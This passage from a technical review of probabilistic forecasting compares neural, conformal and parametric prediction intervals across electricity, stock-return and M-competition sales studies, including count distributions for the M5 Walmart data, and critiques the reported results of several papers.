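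A network can also learn the distribution without assuming its shape. Hanus and Baruník (2025), in *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, trained a network for each hour to output the probability that the German price would fall below each of 31 thresholds, taken from the quantiles of past prices. A penalty discourages probabilities that fall as the threshold rises. They found their network more accurate than the Johnson's SU network and quantile regression in some periods but not others, and recommend it as a complement to them. The outermost thresholds are the 1% and 99% quantiles of past prices, so the network has no direct information about more extreme prices. The only comparison method with a fitted error distribution again used an earlier price as its forecast and assumed normal errors, and the Johnson's SU network kept its 2018 settings.

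### Does the output matter more than the architecture?

He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, claim that for share returns the output distribution (the head) matters more than the rest of the network (the backbone). They combined four architectures with three outputs and forecast monthly returns on the S&P 500 and its predecessors, using data from 1871 to 2023. They tested the combinations on five separate periods of 128 months each, forecasting 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead.

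The first output is a point forecast with normal errors of constant standard deviation added to it. This is a weak hybrid, because the standard deviation comes from in-sample errors over the entire training history. The second output is a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation, and the third is a mixture of four normal distributions. The table shows the percentage improvement in CRPS over TimesNet with a point output, averaged over the four horizons.

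| Architecture | Point output | Normal output | Mixture output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| DLinear | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| N-BEATS | −0.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| iTransformer | −0.1 | −0.4 | 3.0 |

On average, replacing the point output with the mixture improved the CRPS by 3.7 percentage points, while the best and worst architectures differed by 1.9 points when averaged over the three outputs. This supports the claim that the choice of output matters more than the choice of architecture, but not for every output. Among networks with normal output, the best and worst architectures differed by 4.0 points, more than the average gain from the mixture. N-BEATS with normal output also beat two of the four architectures with mixture output.

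The comparison exaggerates the gain because the hybrid is weak. Its 90% intervals covered 96% of outcomes, compared with 88% to 96% for the normal output and 88% to 93% for the mixture. If the errors were normal, 96% coverage would mean the standard deviation was 25% too large, which alone would make the CRPS 1.4% worse. The cause may be the volatile 1930s, which are in every training set. A hybrid fitted to recent held-out errors could avoid much of this loss. He and Zhang also report 92.5% coverage for the same output's 95% intervals. That figure and the 96% cannot come from the same test, because the 95% interval always contains the 90% one.

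Sampling error is also a problem. For one-month-ahead forecasts from N-BEATS with mixture output, the average improvement is 6.4%, but the paper's 95% confidence interval of −2.3% to 3.9% does not include that figure. He and Zhang attribute the mismatch to a different way of averaging over the five periods.

The GARCH baseline's results contradict the claim more directly. One month ahead, GARCH improved the CRPS by 17.0% with the point output, 14.6% with the normal output and 12.9% with the mixture. All three GARCH versions beat every network, and the one with the simplest output did best. By these figures, replacing the network with GARCH helped far more than changing the output.

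However, the figures are doubtful. Another table in the paper gives −0.75% for GARCH with normal errors instead of +14.6%. The larger improvements are also implausible. In the earlier example of errors that alternate between standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.32, knowing the right one every time improves the CRPS by only 5% over a constant normal distribution.

Six months ahead, GARCH was 43% to 51% worse than the baseline. He and Zhang attribute this to its forecasts returning to the long-run mean and volatility, but a fault in the multi-step calculation seems more likely than a limitation of GARCH. A forecast with the right long-run mean and volatility should be about as good as the baseline, which is itself close to a constant distribution. With normal errors, a CRPS 40% worse would require a standard deviation nearly three times too large or close to zero. GARCH did not do this badly on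 daily returns, where GARCH with a mixture improved the CRPS by about 4% up to 20 days ahead, compared with an average of 1% for the networks with mixture output.

The monthly loss limits show that coverage can be close to the target on average but not in individual periods. Returns breached the 5% limit in 4.1% of months for GARCH with a mixture and 6.4% for N-BEATS with a mixture. GARCH was closer to the target overall, but it passed the Kupiec test in only three of the five periods, while N-BEATS passed in all five.

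A learned scale can also make forecasts much worse. On the daily level of the VIX, the normal output's CRPS was 24% worse than the baseline's, while the mixture's was 4% better. On the euro–dollar exchange rate, the normal output was 7% worse, and neither the point output nor the mixture differed noticeably from the baseline. Even on share returns, where the mixture did best overall, its pinball loss at the 1% level was 7% higher than that of the constant normal distribution, because the mixture's tails were too light.

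He and Zhang did not test a hybrid that combines a network's point forecast with GARCH errors. Adding one to their test would show how much of the mixture's gain comes from a changing error scale, which a hybrid can also provide.

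## Tests across many series, and lognormal errors for positive quantities

A ranking of methods from one market, such as German electricity, may not hold in others. Testing on many series can show whether it does, and also measures average coverage precisely. Twelve monthly forecasts for each of 3,000 series give 36,000 outcomes. For a 90% interval, the standard error of coverage is then 0.16 percentage points if every outcome falls inside or outside its interval independently, and 0.55 points if the twelve outcomes for each series all fall inside or all fall outside together. Series from the same months also share shocks such as recessions, which make the true standard error larger.

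Averaging coverage over series can hide failures, just as averaging over time can. The average may exactly equal the nominal level even if no single series has calibrated intervals.

### Normal and conformal intervals for monthly sales

Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight kinds of 90% prediction interval on more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries, including fashion, restaurants and electronics. Sabashvili used an automatically tuned ARIMA model to forecast each series up to 12 months ahead. The parametric intervals assume normally distributed errors and extend 1.645 standard deviations either side of the forecast, using the ARIMA model's formula for the standard deviation at each horizon.

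| Method | Source of the width | Average coverage reached 90% | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal by horizon | Ranked recent errors, separately for each horizon | Yes | Best |
| Parametric | ARIMA formula, normal errors | Yes | Second |
| Adaptive conformal | Ranked errors, adjusted after each hit or miss | Yes | Third |
| Autocorrelated multi-step conformal | As above, plus a forecast of the next error | Yes | Significantly worse than the top three |
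| Global conformal | Errors pooled from other series | Yes | Significantly worse than the top three |
| Forecasting library's own conformal method | Errors from several past windows | No | Outside the top three |
| EnbPI | Errors of an ensemble trained on resampled data | No | Outside the top three |
| SPCI | Predicted quantiles of the next error | No, lowest of all | Outside the top three |

The top three methods did not differ significantly at first, but Sabashvili added more series, which separated them into the order shown. The paper shows coverage in a chart and compares interval scores by average rank, with no separate results for width, so the first method's lead over the parametric intervals could be very small.

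Normal intervals may have done well partly because they were tested at the 90% level. As calculated earlier, a normal distribution fitted to heavy-tailed errors gives 90% intervals that are slightly too wide, which offsets some of the undercoverage from ignoring estimation error. At the 99% level, fitting a normal distribution to heavy-tailed errors and ignoring estimation error would both reduce coverage.

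The first two methods also differ in more than their error distribution. The parametric intervals use in-sample errors, while the split conformal intervals use held-out errors. The two methods also used different software to fit ARIMA, so their point forecasts may have differed. None of the eight methods used the simplest hybrid design, which fits a normal distribution to the held-out errors at each horizon.

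The global method scores poorly because it is designed to cover all 12 months of a forecast at once with 90% probability. This allows a miss rate of only 10%/12, or 0.83%, for each month. With normal errors, its intervals are therefore 60% wider than a 90% interval for a single month. The library's own method may have failed because it used too few past errors. Sabashvili left all settings at their defaults, and a split conformal interval needs at least nine held-out errors to reach 90%. EnbPI and SPCI also had the worst local coverage in Cho and Matteson's rolling tests, so their weakness is not specific to sales data or ARIMA.

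### Neural forecasts with constant and varying widths

Unlike Sabashvili, who deliberately excluded neural networks, Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) used them throughout *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*. They tested 130 series in six groups: weekly M4 competition series, daily M4 series, monthly economic data, daily pedestrian counts, solar power and wind power. All forecasts are one step ahead, and the last 10% of each series is the test period.

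The method starts from a network that gives a set of possible outcomes instead of one number. The set can come from quantile regression, repeated forecasts with dropout, or an ensemble of 15 networks. The analyst scores how unusual each recent outcome was relative to its set and takes the 90% quantile of those scores. The interval consists of the values that would score no higher than that quantile.

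The score determines how the interval's width varies. Using the absolute error gives an almost constant width. Dividing that error by the standard deviation of the set of possible outcomes makes the interval wider when those outcomes are more spread out. A nearest-neighbour score measures how far the actual outcome lies from the closest members of the set, so the interval can also be asymmetric.

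The table shows average coverage of the 90% intervals, followed by a modified interval score, for LSTM networks. Schweizer and colleagues divide the score by the range of the test data so they can average it across series.

| Series | Ensemble, constant width | Ensemble, scaled by spread | Quantile regression, constant width | Quantile regression, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 weekly | 90%, 0.48 | 90%, 0.45 | 90%, 0.47 | 88%, 0.41 |
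| M4 daily | 87%, 0.35 | 93%, 0.26 | 84%, 0.50 | 89%, 0.33 |
| Economic | 85%, 0.75 | 88%, 0.61 | 83%, 0.94 | 91%, 0.72 |
| Solar power | 90%, 0.58 | 91%, 0.51 | 90%, 0.60 | 91%, 0.36 |
| Wind power | 83%, 0.93 | 84%, 0.72 | 85%, 0.84 | 88%, 0.49 |

Letting the interval width vary lowered the score in every row, by 6% to 26% for the ensembles and 13% to 42% for quantile regression. The score fell most for solar and wind power, which are never negative and often close to zero. A constant-width interval around a forecast near zero includes impossible negative values and is too wide in calm or dark hours.

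Varying an interval's width helps only if the width follows the noise in the outcome. The spread from dropout measures how sensitive a network is to losing some of its neurons, which may have little to do with that noise. On the weekly series, dividing the LSTM's errors by this spread lowered coverage from 90% to 82% and worsened the score from 0.50 to 0.60. With a convolutional network, coverage fell to 75% and the score almost doubled.

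Average coverage describes individual series well in some groups but not others. For solar power, the coverage of constant-width intervals varied between series with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, no more than chance would produce in about 440 forecasts. For the economic series, the quantile-regression network's constant-width intervals had an average coverage of 83%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Chance alone would produce about 3.5 points with 72 forecasts per series, so some economic series had coverage far below the average. Using the nearest-neighbour score roughly halved the standard deviation, to 14 points.

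The modified score also penalises undercoverage more heavily than the ordinary interval score does. In a series with 72 test forecasts, the extra penalty starts when coverage falls below 84%. At 80% coverage, it makes the penalty for each miss about 1.5 times as large. The modified score can therefore favour wider intervals than the ordinary score does. Schweizer and colleagues also dropped series that two or more of their models forecast poorly, keeping 18 to 27 of the 30 series drawn for each group. The results therefore apply to series that neural networks can forecast reasonably well.

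The study supports using a changing scale, but none of its methods used a parametric error distribution, so it does not show whether a t or lognormal shape would work as well as ranked scores.

### Undercoverage in the early forecasting competitions

The M competitions are public forecasting contests that the statistician Spyros Makridakis began about four decades ago. The first had 1,001 series. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* found that the share of observations outside the intervals was about the stated share in the data used to fit the models, but far higher when the models forecast new values. This was true for most series, horizons and methods.

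The third competition, M3, had 3,003 series. Its participants did not submit intervals, but others later calculated them for standard methods. freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) reports that nominal 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes with automatic exponential smoothing and 88% with automatic ARIMA. The intervals therefore missed at least twice as often as the nominal 5%. If the errors were normal, the intervals were 16% and 21% too narrow, respectively.

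*Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) found that simulating future paths from fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA models gave even narrower intervals than the formulas did. The paper's own Bayesian model had better interval scores on M3 but still underestimated the tails. For yearly series, 2.8% of outcomes exceeded its 99% quantile, instead of 1%.

### How the M4 winner set its intervals

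The M4 competition of 2018 covered point forecasts and 95% intervals for 100,000 series. Its interval measure was the interval score divided by the average error of a naive forecast on the same series' past data. Dividing by this error puts series with different units on one scale, but it gives great weight to series that were stable and then changed. At the 95% level, a miss by ten times the past naive error adds 400 to the score for that period. If one series in a hundred has misses of this size in every forecast period, the overall average rises by 4.

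Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a combination of exponential smoothing and an LSTM. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes how it works:

1. Exponential smoothing estimates the current level and seasonal pattern of each series.
2. The method divides recent values by the level and seasonal factors and takes logarithms.
3. A network trained on many series outputs both limits of the interval for every horizon.
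4. The method takes the exponential of these outputs and multiplies them by the level and seasonal factors.

*M4 Forecasting Competition* (Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua, 2018) reports that the training loss for the limits was the interval score without the division by naive error. The method combines two forecasting techniques and does not fit a distribution to forecast errors. Its limits are always positive and proportional to the level, as in a lognormal interval, but the network determines how far each limit lies from the forecast.

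In backtests, Smyl's point forecasts were too high when trained with absolute error on the log scale, so Smyl trained for a quantile between 45% and 49% instead of the median. Smyl suggests that the logarithm caused the bias. However, the exponential of the median log value is the median on the original scale, so absolute error on the log scale should not cause the bias by itself.

The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice* states that the two most accurate methods also specified their 95% intervals correctly. The organisers knew of no earlier methods that had done so; previous methods had considerably underestimated the uncertainty.

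Simple parametric intervals were still competitive. According to *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019), the fourth-best intervals came from the organisers' exponential smoothing model with normal errors, which treated its estimated parameters as exact. *A simple combination of univariate models* describes the sixth-placed method, which took the median of the intervals from four statistical models. The competition shows that a network trained across many series can set better interval limits than a normal distribution fitted to one series, but it does not compare the two around the same point forecast.

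### Learned sales forecasts with fitted factors in M5

In the uncertainty track of the 2020 M5 competition, entrants forecast nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series of daily Walmart sales, up to 28 days ahead, and were scored by pinball loss. The series covered 12 levels of aggregation, from the company's total sales down to one product in one store. The software company Lokad, whose team took part, notes that all levels had equal weight in the score. The 30,490 product-store series therefore counted for only a twelfth of the score, although they made up 71% of the collection.

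Januschowski, Wang and colleagues point out in *Forecasting with trees* that boosted trees dominated the leading entries. The third-placed entry, which Nasios and Vogklis (2023) describe in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, was close to the hybrid design. They combined boosted trees and neural networks into one point forecast, treated it as the median, and multiplied it by a fixed factor for each quantile. They chose a separate set of factors for each level to minimise the pinball loss over the last 28 days of known sales.

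They assumed a symmetric distribution for the nine more aggregated levels and a skewed one for the other three, without naming the families. Anonymous notes on the leading solutions, *Uncertainty 上位の解法*, identify them as the normal and skew-normal distributions. The table gives some of the factors, and its last column shows the product of the two limits of the 95% interval.

| Level | 2.5% | 25% | 75% | 97.5% | 2.5% × 97.5% |
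|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 0.922 | 0.973 | 1.027 | 1.078 | 0.99 |
| Department in one store | 0.793 | 0.934 | 1.066 | 1.208 | 0.96 |
| Product, all stores | 0.416 | 0.795 | 1.218 | 1.720 | 0.72 |
| Product in one state | 0.254 | 0.708 | 1.336 | 2.158 | 0.55 |
| Product in one store | 0.055 | 0.446 | 1.884 | 3.548 | 0.20 |

If the forecast is the median and the errors are lognormal, the limits of a 95% interval are the forecast multiplied by exp(−1.96s) and exp(1.96s), where s is the standard deviation of the log errors. The product of these two factors is 1. For total sales the product is almost 1, but this is weak evidence for lognormal errors because, with errors of about 4%, the lognormal interval (0.925 to 1.081 times the forecast) is almost the same as the symmetric one.

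For single products, the factors are skewed to the right, but less than a lognormal distribution would be. If the product-level factors are exactly right and an analyst fits a lognormal distribution that matches the width of the central 67% interval on the log scale, the fitted 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 1.88 times the forecast. By interpolation between the factors, about 6% of outcomes would fall below that interval and 1% above it, instead of 2.5% on each side. Total coverage would be about 93%, which is close to 95% despite the uneven tails.

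Stock shortages may explain some of the extra weight in the lower tail. When a product runs out, sales fall to zero even if demand is unchanged, and a lognormal error cannot produce zero sales. The factors come from a single 28-day period and an assumed shape, so the calculation is only a rough guide to the true distribution.

At the product-store level, Nasios and Vogklis gave the fixed factors a weight of only 20% in the final quantiles. The other 80% came from quantiles of each product's own past sales, mostly over the last year and the last 28 days. At the product-state level, the factors had a weight of 91%. They report that combining different models moved them up almost 90 places, and that these corrections then raised them into the prize-winning places.

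*GoodsForecast second-place solution in M5 Uncertainty track* (Mamonov, Golubyatnikov and colleagues, 2022) also relied on past sales, combining a histogram of them with an estimate of the trend and a machine-learning model for outside influences.

### Count distributions for series with many zeros

About 68% of the daily product-store sales in M5 are zero, so a lognormal distribution would need a separate probability of zero. The 97.5% quantile of all sales is then the 92% quantile of the positive sales. But many positive sales are 1, 2 or 3, and a continuous distribution describes such small counts poorly.

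The negative binomial distribution handles zeros and small counts together. If its mean is λ and its dispersion parameter is θ, then

variance = λ(1 + θ), and P(0) = (1 + θ)^(−λ/θ).

As θ approaches zero, the negative binomial distribution becomes the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For a product that sells 0.5 units a day on average, the Poisson distribution gives a 61% chance of no sales and a 1.4% chance of selling three or more. A negative binomial with θ = 1 gives 71% and 5.0%. Under the negative binomial, the analyst would therefore need more stock to meet demand on 97.5% of days, although the average forecast is the same.

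de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, used this distribution in their M5 entry. Exponential smoothing and seasonal multipliers set the mean, maximum likelihood set θ, and 10,000 simulated paths gave the quantiles. The entry came first at the product-store level and sixth of 909 overall. For product totals, they added up sales in different stores as if they were independent, which makes intervals too narrow if a holiday or promotion affects all stores at once.

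Their forecaster was statistical, but the same error model could take its mean from boosted trees. With a constant θ, the model's standard deviation falls as a percentage of the mean as sales grow, whereas a lognormal model's errors stay proportional to the forecast. For θ = 1, the standard deviation is 141% of the mean at an average of one unit a day and 14% at 100 units. The M5 factors also narrow sharply as sales are added together, although they compare different levels of aggregation rather than large and small forecasts at one level.

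Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, compared seven count distributions at the product-store level. The parameters of each distribution came from linear equations based on past sales, the day of the week, the product and the store. Ziel scored the forecasts with the pinball loss at the nine M5 quantiles and compared them with ARIMA, the best of the official benchmarks.

The Poisson, negative binomial and generalised Poisson distributions did best, with losses about 8% below ARIMA's. Choosing a distribution for each group of similar products reduced losses further, to just over 10% below ARIMA's. The best competition entries improved on ARIMA by about 12% at this level, but Ziel's equations left out prices and holidays.

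The Poisson result is surprising because Ziel also found that a simple Poisson fit greatly underestimates the number of zeros, while a negative binomial comes much closer. One explanation is that the equations already predict some of the variation that a simple fit treats as noise. Another is that most of the gain over ARIMA came at the 50% and 75% quantiles, where the tail has little effect. An average over nine quantiles would therefore be a poor test for a shop that wants to meet demand on 99% of days.

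Several other M5 entries used a parametric distribution only to train the point forecast. Nasios and Vogklis trained their boosted trees with a Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros and a long right tail, but they built their intervals from the factors and past sales. Ziel notes that the usual software adjusts only the mean of the Tweedie distribution and uses the same dispersion parameter for every product, store and date. Ziel identified only one leading team that used a zero-inflated distribution, which was a Poisson distribution with an extra probability of zero. That team came seventh.

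### Where a lognormal error is still plausible

There is little retail evidence on lognormal errors around machine-learning forecasts, and it is indirect. None of these M5 entries fitted a lognormal distribution to held-out errors, and coverage was calculated from Nasios and Vogklis's factors rather than measured directly. Ziel's comparison included neither lognormal nor gamma distributions.

House prices and travel times are always positive and vary almost continuously, so the problems with zeros and small counts do not apply to them. Those problems apply to river flow only where rivers run dry. Realised volatility is also positive, but Parrella and Wu built their intervals for it from simulated returns, not from a lognormal fit. Retail results therefore cannot show whether lognormal errors suit these quantities.

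A direct test would hold the learned forecasts fixed and compare lognormal errors, gamma errors and ranked log errors. Ranked log errors still assume that errors grow in proportion to the forecast, but not that they are lognormal, so comparing them with the lognormal fit would isolate the effect of the distribution's shape. The test should count misses below and above the interval separately, at both low and high forecasts, because a constant log-scale can give the right total coverage with intervals that are too narrow for small values and too wide for large ones.
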